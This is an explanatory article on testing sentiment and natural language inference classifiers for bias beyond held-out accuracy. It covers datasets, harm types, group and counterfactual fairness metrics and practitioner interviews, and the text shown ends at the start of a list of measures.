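# Testing sentiment and natural language inference classifiers for bias beyond held-out accuracy

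## Sentiment and inference classifiers, and what held-out accuracy measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set. Developers usually judge one by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct labels on test examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A classifier can have high held-out accuracy and still give different labels to sentences that differ only in the group of people they mention, or make more mistakes on text by some groups of writers than by others. Researchers have built several kinds of test to find such differences, and much of that work concerns classifiers for sentiment and natural language inference.

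### The two tasks

A sentiment classifier labels or scores a text as negative, neutral or positive. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, uses the term more broadly, for any automatic detection of emotion or attitude, but the usual output is one of those three labels, a star rating or a number between 0 and 1. *SentiWords* (2015), a paper on sentiment dictionaries, gives a positive label and a score of +0.97 to a typical example from a film review: "One of the finest, most humane and important Holocaust movies ever made." Adding up pleasant and unpleasant words would be an unreliable way to score this sentence, since "Holocaust" mostly appears in grim contexts.

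The right label sometimes depends on convention. Mohammad imagines a speaker, Sarah, who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The crisis is terrible, but Sarah may only be reading the news. Developers have to decide beforehand whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral, and accuracy then measures agreement with their decision.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the task for their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral,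 because the dogs may be fully grown and there may be no stick. The labels reflect everyday judgement rather than strict logic. The couch sentence contradicts the premise only if both describe the same photograph, which the annotators assumed.

Developers build classifiers for these tasks in two ways. To make a fine-tuned classifier, they take a language model already trained on large amounts of text, such as Google's BERT or its successor RoBERTa, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives the text along with an instruction, for instance to answer "positive", "negative" or "neutral". It needs no labelled training set, and by 2026 prompted models have taken over much of the work that once required fine-tuning. Researchers still use older benchmarks to test such models. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluated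 large language models on two inference datasets from the 2010s. The term "held-out" fits these tests more loosely, because a prompted model has no training set from the same source as the test, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the text it learned from included the test examples.

### Datasets and uses

Five datasets recur in research on bias in these classifiers.

- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, had three people rate every phrase in them from very negative to very positive. A popular version, SST-2, keeps only the labels positive and negative.
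- IMDb holds 50,000 longer film reviews, half positive and half negative according to the reviewers' own star ratings, with the middling ones left out.
- SemEval-2018 is a set of English, Arabic and Spanish tweets from a research competition. Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, used crowd workers' comparisons to place tweets between 0 (most negative) and 1 (most positive).
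- SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus, is the collection by Bowman and colleagues: about 570,000 pairs, with photo captions as premises and hypotheses by crowd workers.
- MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected it in much the same way, but took the premises from ten genres of American English, among them telephone calls, travel guides and fiction.

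Sentiment classifiers have many uses outside research. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) lists marketing, risk management, market research, politics, financial prediction and the study of students' and patients' behaviour.

Inference classifiers are more often used as components of other systems. One use is checking a summary against its source. The source is the premise, each sentence of the summary is a hypothesis, and a sentence that the source does not entail is probably an error. Another use is zero-shot labelling, which means sorting texts into categories that have no training examples. *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The text is the premise, a template turns each candidate label into a hypothesis (such as "this text is about sport"), and the classifier's entailment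 judgements determine which label is chosen. If the classifier responds differently to different groups, that difference can carry over into the labels or error reports.

### What a held-out split carries over from its source

To measure held-out accuracy, researchers collect texts from one source, obtain labels for them and split them into three sets. They train the model on the largest set, use a development set to choose between versions of the model, and then calculate the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set it has not seen. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Its correct labels are those chosen by a majority of five annotators. Individual annotators agreed with that majority 89% of the time.

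Splitting the data into training and test sets guards against memorising, provided that related examples stay in the same part. Bowman and colleagues made sure that each photo caption in SNLI appears in only one part. The IMDb training and test sets cover different films. In an older collection of 2,000 film reviews, by contrast, about half the test reviews had the same film and label as a review in the training data, so a classifier could score higher by learning the names of characters.

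Neither precaution changes where the data came from. Training and test sets still share the same topics, writers and omissions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call this problem "systematic gaps" in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They note that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. A classifier that ruled out entailment whenever "cat" appeared would therefore lose almost no test accuracy, even though the rule is wrong. Such a pattern, which results from how people wrote or labelled the data, is called an annotation artifact.

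Gaps also come from the way researchers choose texts. The SemEval-2018 organisers found their tweets by searching Twitter for 50 to 100 terms per emotion, such as "angry", "annoyed" and "miffed". This found plenty of emotional tweets, but most of them express emotion in the words on the list. To offset this, the organisers took 100 tweets per emotion that ended in a telltale hashtag, emoticon or emoji and cut it off, which is a small correction for a set of 1,400.

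How much accuracy falls on data from a new source varies a good deal. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the strongest inference models of its time, separately on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested both versions on SNLI. The version trained on SNLI scored 86.7%, and the one trained on MultiNLI scored 60.7%. But ESIM did about as well on the five MultiNLI genres absent from its training set (72.1%) as on the five included in it (72.3%), so new subject matter alone need not lower accuracy. A plausible reason is that the same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for all ten genres under similar instructions, so their writing habits stayed constant while the premises changed.

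Classifiers with the same held-out accuracy can also perform very differently on other data. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI five times, varying the settings and the random starting point, and kept runs that scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on the development set. When the five models sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic, their accuracy ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. Five runs is a small sample, and sorting by topic is very different from the task the models were trained on, but a developer could not have used the MultiNLI scores to choose among them.

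### Two ways accuracy can miss a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference in a classifier's scores or errors between groups, whether or not it does any harm. To find one, researchers must first know which texts concern which group. Most rely on identity terms, which are words, phrases or names that signal membership of a social group, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "Jamal". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) used a list of 785 terms for gender, race or ethnicity, and age. No list is complete, and some terms are ambiguous. According to that paper, earlier lists sometimes omitted "black" and "white" because the words so often refer to colours. Identity terms also rarely show who wrote a text, since people seldom name their own group when they write.

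Suppose a test set has 10,000 texts, 200 of which mention a certain group. If a classifier mislabels 30% of those 200 texts and 5% of the other 9,800, it makes 60 + 490 = 550 errors, and its accuracy is 94.5%. If it had mislabelled 5% of all the texts, its accuracy would have been 95%, so the sixfold error rate on texts that mention the group lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

If a share *p* of the texts mentions the group, and the error rates are *e*₁ for those texts and *e*₀ for the rest, the disparity lowers accuracy by *p*(*e*₁ − *e*₀). Here that is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. When the group is small, the loss is small however many errors the classifier makes on it. If it got all 200 texts wrong, accuracy would still be 93.1%. Half a point is also less than the spread between the five MultiNLI runs that Ma and colleagues treated as equally good, so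 a developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Accuracy can also be reported separately for each group instead of averaged across all of them. Williams and colleagues were able to do this for genres because every sentence pair in MultiNLI has a genre label. Their overall accuracy was 72.2%, but it ranged from 67.9% on articles from *Slate* magazine to 74.8% on government documents. Few datasets have a comparable label for the people mentioned in a text or for its author.

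Breaking results down by group can't reveal a disparity if the test set has no text that would show it. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* left out several tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language benchmarks, because too few of their examples mentioned a group to support any conclusion. A test set may also mention a group but lack the kind of sentence on which the model shows bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a BERT model on the movie reviews in SST-2, where it reached 92.7% accuracy. They then gave it short statements such as "I am a black woman", changing the identity term. The model always predicted negative when the term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". Movie reviews rarely contain such statements, so those in a held-out set were unlikely to reveal the problem.

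SST-2 has no neutral label, which complicates that result. The model did badly on neutral sentences of every kind, failing 94.6% of a set of short, plainly neutral ones even though Ribeiro and colleagues accepted any middling probability as a neutral answer. The missing label explains why the model did not call the statements about groups neutral, but not why it called them negative for some groups and positive for others.

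Ribeiro and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot in how models handle negation, which is unrelated to identity. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain some form of negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. But it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa, whose overall accuracy was about two points higher than BERT's, failed on only 7.2% of them. The validation sentences contain negation as film reviewers use it, and BERT's high accuracy on them did not carry over to the simple sentences.

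### Kinds of test

Tests for bias therefore add texts that the held-out set lacks, or group texts differently. Gardner and colleagues have experts edit test examples so that the correct label changes, and they warn that a model can pass such a test and still have faults, although failing it does reveal one. The same is true of bias tests. The commercial sentiment services that Ribeiro and colleagues examined labelled all the "I am a black woman" statements neutral, and the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

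A template test fills the slots of fixed sentences with different identity terms and compares the outputs. A test with counterfactual pairs rewrites a real text so that, ideally, only the group changes. A trigger test looks for a word or short phrase that pushes a classifier towards one label on almost any input. Other studies collect text that members of different groups wrote and compare the classifier's error rates across groups. An audit of a commercial system submits texts to it and examines the outputs, usually without access to the model or its training data.

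## When a difference between groups counts as harm

To call a measured difference between groups harmful, we have to say what it does to people. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores restaurant reviews slightly lower when they mention a waiter called Jamal than when they mention one called Greg. Jamal loses money if the owner uses the scores to set bonuses, but it is hard to name anyone who is worse off if a researcher computes the scores and then deletes them.

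### Three types of harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harm from representational harm. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) and many later works have adopted this distinction, and researchers now often add a third type, quality-of-service harm.

An allocative harm is the loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job, because of a system's output. An employer might use a sentiment classifier to score applicants' written answers and interview only applicants who score above a certain threshold. If answers that mention a mosque score lower, Muslim applicants get fewer interviews. A charity might use a natural language inference classifier to sort requests for help by whether each one entails "This person needs urgent help." If the classifier finds entailment less often when the request comes from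 an old man, old men wait longer.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines representational harm as showing some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeaning them or failing to recognise that they exist. A website that displays a mood label beside each post would do this if it marked "I am gay" as negative, the label that the BERT model tested by Ribeiro and colleagues gave such statements. A tool that uses an inference classifier to tell readers which statements an article supports could also cause this harm. If the article mentions a doctor and the tool lists "A man treated the patient" as supported, it repeats the assumption that doctors are men.

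A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group of users than for another. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists three forms: people may feel alienated, have to put in extra work, or get less benefit from the service. A sentiment tool that checks the tone of outgoing emails is less useful to speakers of Nigerian English if it misjudges their emails more often. An inference classifier that checks summaries creates extra work if it flags correct sentences when the source is in Indian English, because users then have to check those sentences themselves.

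One disparity can cause several of these harms. Blodgett and colleagues describe studies of classifiers for offensive language that rated tweets as more offensive when they contained features of African-American English. Such ratings could give people a worse opinion of the dialect. They could also lead a platform to remove more of its speakers' tweets, or push speakers to change how they write. The way harms are classified has also changed. In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues still counted differences in performance as a representational harm.

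### What studies of bias leave unsaid

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language systems, all available before May 2020. Fifteen concerned sentiment analysis. For each paper, they recorded the harm cited as the reason for studying bias and the harm the methods measured or were meant to reduce. The counts below exclude 20 surveys and frameworks, and a paper could fall into more than one category.

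| Category | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers whose methods address it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

"Questionable correlations" are links between a system's output and language typical of a group, such as its members' names. The biggest mismatch, in the first row, is that thirty papers warned of losses such as jobs and loans, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers found stereotypes and then justified the work by imagining what would happen if an employer used the system to filter CVs, but they didn't test any filter. About a third of the papers (32%) gave no moral reason at all and often treated the disparity as a problem of system performance.

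Researchers also used "racial bias" for very different findings, such as sentiment scores that changed with the names in a sentence and offensiveness scores that were higher for tweets in African-American English. The first concerns the people a text mentions, and the second concerns the people who write it. Removing one disparity would not necessarily remove the other.

Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, and to explain the values behind that judgement. "The classifier gives lower scores to sentences with African-American names" does not meet this standard. A fuller statement is that a landlord who ranked tenants' references with the classifier would turn away more Black applicants, and that this would be unjust because they already face discrimination in housing. A reader can dispute that statement, for instance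 by showing that no landlord uses the classifier this way.

Blodgett and colleagues worry that, without an account of the harm, people end up measuring whatever is easiest to measure, although researchers could reply that a measurement is often useful before anyone knows what harm it points to. The failure to specify harms continued after their survey. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) sorted 43 bias measures by the harms they relate to and found that the original papers often left the connection unstated. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) report that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define it.

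### From a score gap to an effect on a person

A difference between groups can lead to allocative harm in four steps: the classifier gives different scores when the group changes, the difference in score changes a label, someone uses the label to make a decision, and the decision leaves a person worse off. The disparity can disappear or grow at any step.

The second step depends on the cut-off, the score at which the label changes. Suppose a classifier scores texts from 0 to 1 and labels everything below 0.5 negative, and changing the group in a text lowers its score by 0.03. Only texts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.53 get a new label. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those are 3% of all texts.

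Real scores are seldom spread evenly. If *f*(*s*) is the density of scores at *s*, the share of texts that cross a cut-off *c* after a downward shift of *δ* is the area under *f* between *c* and *c* + *δ*, or roughly *δ* × *f*(*c*) when the shift is small. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 11.8% of texts lie between 0.50 and 0.53, about four times as many as before. If the classifier is instead nearly always confident, with 90% of scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 and the other 10% spread evenly in between, the same shift changes the label of fewer than 0.4% of texts. A gap of 0.03 can therefore be trivial or serious, and readers cannot tell which if a study reports only the gap.

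An average gap can also hide changes in individual scores. If changing the group raises half the scores by 0.03 and lowers the other half by 0.03, the average gap is zero. If the scores are evenly spread, 3% of texts still get a different label.

Many decisions have no fixed cut-off because candidates compete for a limited number of places. The same gap in scores can then produce a larger ratio between two groups' selection rates when fewer candidates are selected. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants would both have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the classifier lowers every score in the second group by 0.03. If the top half of all applicants get an interview, the rates are 51.5% for the first group and 48.5% for the second. If only the top 10% get one, the rates are 11.5% and 8.5%. If only the top 2% do, they are 3.5% and 0.5%, so applicants in the first group are seven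 times as likely to get an interview.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested this problem with ten large language models on two tasks in which the models' predictions decided who received something. They compared common bias metrics, based on average performance gaps or on the distance between two groups' distributions, with the disparities in who was selected. The metrics did not reliably capture those disparities or show which model to choose, so a developer who picked the model with the smallest average gap could end up with one that selects people less fairly.

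The decision determines whether a score that is too low or too high causes harm. An employer who rejects applicants with negative-sounding answers harms those whom the classifier scores too low. A helpline that calls back the angriest customers first harms those whose complaints score too high, because they wait longer. The outcome can also depend on whether a person checks the label. A manager may read the text and overrule a wrong label, or may trust the label without reading the text.

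### When no decision follows

Suppose an inference classifier predicts that "A doctor treated the patient" entails "A man treated the patient." The correct label is neutral, and the error repeats the stereotype that doctors are men. If nobody uses the label to make a decision, the error causes no allocative harm, but it may cause representational harm.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, give the example of a person whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves for a loan. If the label is wrong and leads the applicant to think less of themselves, it has done harm even though they got the loan. This harm can occur only if the applicant learns of the label. Similarly, in the doctor case, a reader might be affected by seeing "A man treated the patient" marked as supported, but not if the label stays in a researcher's log file.

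Some philosophers would say that a person can be wronged without being worse off, for instance by an insult they never hear about. Diberardino and colleagues consider such wrongs alongside harmful outcomes. On this view, someone could object to the stereotyped label even if it had no effect, but it remains an open question whether a classifier, or the company that built it, can wrong someone in this way.

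Chien and Danks argue that representational harm consists of changes in people's minds, including their beliefs, feelings and sense of what they can do. They treat hostile behaviour as only a symptom. They criticise earlier definitions for pointing to an association in a system's output without explaining how it makes anything worse. To measure the harm, they suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as those for social anxiety or feelings of inadequacy, and giving them to people before and after they use a system. They admit that this would be difficult because users may not answer, some effects could take years to appear, and those effects would be hard to trace to a particular conversation.

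Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, looked for such effects in experiments on image search. They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans stereotypically associate with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, were associated with the same gender by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated them as stereotypically associated with men. Researchers evidently can't rely on their own intuitions about which errors are stereotyped.

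They then showed 600 people search results from an imaginary phone album. Some participants saw results in which the software had wrongly detected ovens in photos of women, which fits a stereotype. Others saw the same mistake in photos of men, or a neutral mistake, such as bowls wrongly detected in photos of women. The researchers measured participants' beliefs and attitudes about women and how participants labelled new photos. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups.

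The result was different when a further 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found various errors, from 0 to 9. They rated errors that fit a stereotype 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women, but among men it was 0.18, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues call this kind of harm experiential, and use "pragmatic harm" for measurable changes in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

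Finding no pragmatic harm is weak evidence that stereotyped errors are harmless. Participants saw the errors only during a survey of about ten minutes, and Wang and colleagues think the effects of stereotypes are probably too gradual and diffuse for such an experiment to detect. The study was also about gender and images, so it applies to sentiment and inference labels only by analogy. It does show that a researcher who counts only changed beliefs as harm may find none even where people report being hurt.

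Reported hurt isn't enough to decide what counts as harm, because some reactions may deserve less weight than others. In another experiment, with 300 people, women were more upset by errors that fit a stereotype, and men by errors that went against one. Men objected especially to software that wrongly detected items such as lipstick on men. Wang and colleagues suggest that such reactions may come from threatened masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and they argue that designers should give them less weight. Doing so requires a moral standard other than how bad people feel. Chien and Danks's definition would require one too, since the men's distress is also a change in someone's mind.

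Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give an account of harm that does not require researchers to measure feelings. Speech act theory, which began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is meant as a request, and one possible effect is that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a language system's output does, much as a question can make a request. Each has the effect of entrenching a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system produces the output. Changes in what people believe or feel are further effects, which may come at once or later.

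On this account, a researcher can identify representational harm by examining outputs, without following users for years. Corvi and colleagues also distinguish outputs that harm a group from outputs that only mention it. A question about where the local gay community likes to meet brings a hierarchy to mind without reinforcing it, while "Gay people are weird" reinforces it by giving a reason to treat some people as inferior.

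The account by Corvi and colleagues fits classifiers less well than chatbots. It deals with generated text, although it can include the tags that software gives to images, and a sentiment label on a website is similar to a tag. The bigger difficulty is that Corvi and colleagues look for particular harmful outputs, whereas most tests of classifiers measure differences across many outputs. They classify "Women are terrible at math" as stereotyping, but "Sally is terrible at math" only as a possible harm to Sally, because the sentence doesn't connect her ability with her gender. Many tests of classifiers signal gender or race through first names. Under Corvi and colleagues' method, a low score for one sentence about Sally would not be evidence about women, and the method doesn't examine patterns of lower scores across thousands of women's names.

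Corvi and colleagues' account also leaves it unclear whether the stereotyped label in the doctor example does harm if nobody reads it. If entrenchment happens when a system produces an output, the label would seem to do harm even in a log file. But they also hold that an output gets its meaning from the people who interpret it. An unread output would then have no meaning, and it is difficult to see how it could entrench anything. It is more plausible that representational harm requires an audience, though it does not require a lost job or a measured change in belief. An unread test result is then a warning of what the classifier would do once people see its labels, and a stronger warning if someone intends to show them the labels.

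### Whether equal treatment is always the right standard

All the examples so far assume that the classifier should have given both groups the same output. That is usually reasonable for short neutral statements, since "I am a Muslim" is no more negative than "I am a Christian", but it isn't reasonable for all text. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that researchers have confused telling groups apart with treating them unjustly. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

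One of their counterexamples comes from US employment law. A clothing shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it generally has to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. The same distinction matters for an inference classifier if the premise describes the shop's refusal and the hypothesis is that the shop may have broken the law. Swapping the hijab for a cap should change the label, so a test that required the same label for both would penalise the right answer.

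Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests require a value judgement, such as which of two insults is worse. Correlation tests measure associations, for example by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without specifying whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests too vague to show when a model should distinguish between groups.

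The eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, each have 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer picks out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. The first measure, difference awareness, is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The second, contextual awareness, is *A* / (*A* + *W*), where *A* is the number of correct answers in the first half and *W* is the number of times the model wrongly picks out a group in the second half. A model with 600 correct answers in the first half and 200 unjustified distinctions in the second would score 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero for difference awareness, but it would get a perfect score on a fairness test that rewards identical treatment.

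In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on their new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Instructions meant to remove bias usually made difference awareness worse. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" after being instructed to be fair. A developer who adds such an instruction to a prompted classifier to pass a bias test may therefore lose correct answers elsewhere.

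Chien and Danks also argue that a model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may be describing the economy accurately, and that policymakers could use this information to widen access to credit. They add that removing the association might lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need.

Equal error rates can also conceal harm. If a classifier misses 10% of one group's complaints and 30% of another's, a developer can equalise the rates by making it miss 30% of both. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that strict equality also fails to account for stigma, stereotyping and humiliation, which a person can suffer even when the two groups' error rates match.

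There are still good reasons to keep equal treatment as the default. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to test, because a researcher can change the group and check whether the output changes. It also requires less knowledge of history and context. Recent US legal decisions have moved towards it, although Wang and colleagues do not think these decisions necessarily forbid algorithms that take group differences into account. They also warn that distinguishing between groups in the wrong situation is itself unfair discrimination and can make differences seem natural and fixed. When they prompted models to pay more attention to group differences, difference awareness rose but contextual awareness fell, so a single instruction is unlikely to teach a model when a distinction is justified.

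The normative benchmarks also depend on contested values. In one, the model must say whether more effort should go into increasing the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither in a particular job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answer scored as correct. Wang and colleagues let users choose the benchmarks whose values they accept, and they advise against averaging all eight into one score.

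Equal treatment remains the better standard for most sentiment tests, because nothing in the sentences would justify different labels. Inference tests need more care because their correct labels depend on facts about the world, some of which concern groups. Test writers have to check, for each pair, whether changing the group should change the answer.

### How practitioners use these measurements

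Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included evaluating systems built on large language models (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). Most participants worked for large technology companies or AI start-ups, on products such as search engines, chatbots and content moderation tools. All of them knew of public datasets and benchmarks for representational harm, but no more than two used the same one.

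Participants' most common objections were that a test did not measure what it was supposed to, or did not suit their product. One participant examined a dataset for testing gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of its examples merely contained gendered words. Another needed tests for situations at work, which general conversations did not cover. Half the participants were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model might have seen the test data in training. Few thought about whether a test gave consistent results, perhaps because they had already rejected it for other reasons.

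Several participants said that their employers gave them less incentive to measure representational harms than other kinds, such as quality-of-service harms. Some put off measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it. One participant's team usually built its own test because looking for an existing one took too long.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and interviewed one of them. They found the others through professional contacts, social media and recommendations. They think people who had struggled with public tests were probably more likely to take part.

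Several participants did not know how to interpret a test's result. One described getting a number and having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define the harm before they build a test for it, publish typical results for known datasets and explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with one of 0.8. For a sentiment gap, part of that explanation is the share of labels the gap would change. Only the company using the classifier can calculate this share for its own product, because it depends on the company's cut-off and the texts the classifier receives.

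## How disparities between groups are calculated

The size of a disparity depends partly on which texts a researcher compares, what they record about each one and how they combine the results into a single number. Two reasonable sets of choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

### Group fairness and counterfactual fairness

Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across sets of texts about (or by) different groups. The simplest version, demographic parity, compares how often the classifier gives a certain label. If *Ŷ* is the predicted label and *G* is the group, it requires that

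P(*Ŷ* = negative | *G* = women) = P(*Ŷ* = negative | *G* = men).

This formula ignores whether the labels are correct, so an accurate classifier fails it if the texts about women really are more negative. Equality of opportunity avoids that problem by comparing only texts that have the same correct label, *Y*:

P(*Ŷ* = positive | *Y* = positive, *G* = women) = P(*Ŷ* = positive | *Y* = positive, *G* = men).

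Equalised odds is stricter and requires the classifier to make each of the two kinds of error at the same rate for every group. A false positive is a text that wrongly receives the label under study. For sentiment that label is often "negative", which makes the term confusing, so the examples below describe the error instead.

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and opposite error gaps. Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 100 negative texts about women, and 100 of each about men.

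| Errors per 100 texts | Classifier 1, women | Classifier 1, men | Classifier 2, women | Classifier 2, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive texts labelled negative | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Negative texts labelled positive | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Each classifier makes 50 errors on 400 texts, so both have an accuracy of 87.5%, and this figure is the same for texts about women and texts about men. But Classifier 1 mislabels praise of women 15 percentage points more often than praise of men, and Classifier 2 does the reverse. If a company withholds bonuses from staff whose reviews are classified as negative, the choice of classifier determines whether women or men who were praised lose bonuses more often.

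Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In slightly simplified notation, this means that

P(*Ŷ*(*g*) = *y* | *x*, *g*) = P(*Ŷ*(*g′*) = *y* | *x*, *g*)

for every prediction *y* and every other group *g′*. Here *g* is the person's actual group, *x* is everything else the researcher has observed about them, and *Ŷ*(*g′*) is the prediction they would have received as a member of *g′*.

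In this definition, changing a person's group also changes whatever the group causes. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. People of a certain race also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but its pricing is unfair to these people because some of them would have bought a different car, and paid less, if their race had been different.

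Tests of text classifiers use a narrower version of counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) swap one identity term for another and leave the other words unchanged. If *f*(*x*) is the score for the original text and *f*(*x′*) is the score after the swap, they require |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| to be no larger than a small tolerance *ε*. This is easy to check, but it misses differences that take more than one word to express, as in their example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple."

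### Passing one standard and failing the other

A classifier can satisfy group fairness and fail counterfactual fairness, or the reverse. Silva (2024) makes this point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replying to a claim that the two are equivalent. Garg and colleagues explain how this can happen in text. If one identity term occurs only in sports reports and another only in recipes, a classifier could label all these texts correctly, and so have equal error rates, but give a different label when the terms were swapped.

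Garg and colleagues found that eliminating the counterfactual gap can widen a difference between groups. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. In one version, they replaced every identity term on a list with the same special token, so swapping those terms could not change the score and the counterfactual gap was zero. But the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments detected rose from 0.082 to 0.114, while the corresponding difference for non-toxic comments fell from 0.084 to 0.039. Held-out performance did not reveal these changes. All versions had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, a measure of how reliably a classifier scores toxic comments above non-toxic ones (1 is perfect).

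In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked six large language models whether 8,243 political statements were true or false, varying only the speaker's job title, for example from "Assemblyman" to "Assemblywoman". Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 23.6% of the labels differed between the male and female versions. Yet no model's error rates for the two versions differed by more than 2.81 percentage points, because most of the changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. Some of the changes may be unrelated to gender, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and the paper does not report how often that happened.

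### Three families of measures

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues had surveyed and found 26 measures that compare a system's performance across groups. They showed that 22 of them are variants of three general formulas, each built from two functions. The scoring function, *φ*, turns a set of texts into a score, such as an error rate or the average probability of the label "positive". The comparison function, *d*, turns several scores into one number, for instance by subtraction or division.

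If *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the sets of texts for *k* groups, the three families are as follows.

- Pairwise comparison takes the average of *d*(*φ*(*S*ᵢ), *φ*(*S*ⱼ)) over all pairs of groups. It suits the question of how far the groups differ from one another.
- Background comparison takes the average of *d*(*φ*(*B*), *φ*(*S*ᵢ)) over all groups, where *B* is a background chosen by the researcher. This can be the whole test set, texts about a privileged group or the sentence before any editing.
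- Multi-group comparison calculates *d*(*φ*(*S*₁), …, *φ*(*S*ₖ)) from all the groups at once, for instance as the highest score minus the lowest.

Each family has a group version and a counterfactual version. In the group version, *S*ᵢ contains every test text about group *i*. In the counterfactual version, researchers compare the variants of one source sentence at a time, then average the results over all source sentences.

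Four well-known measures fit into the scheme like this:

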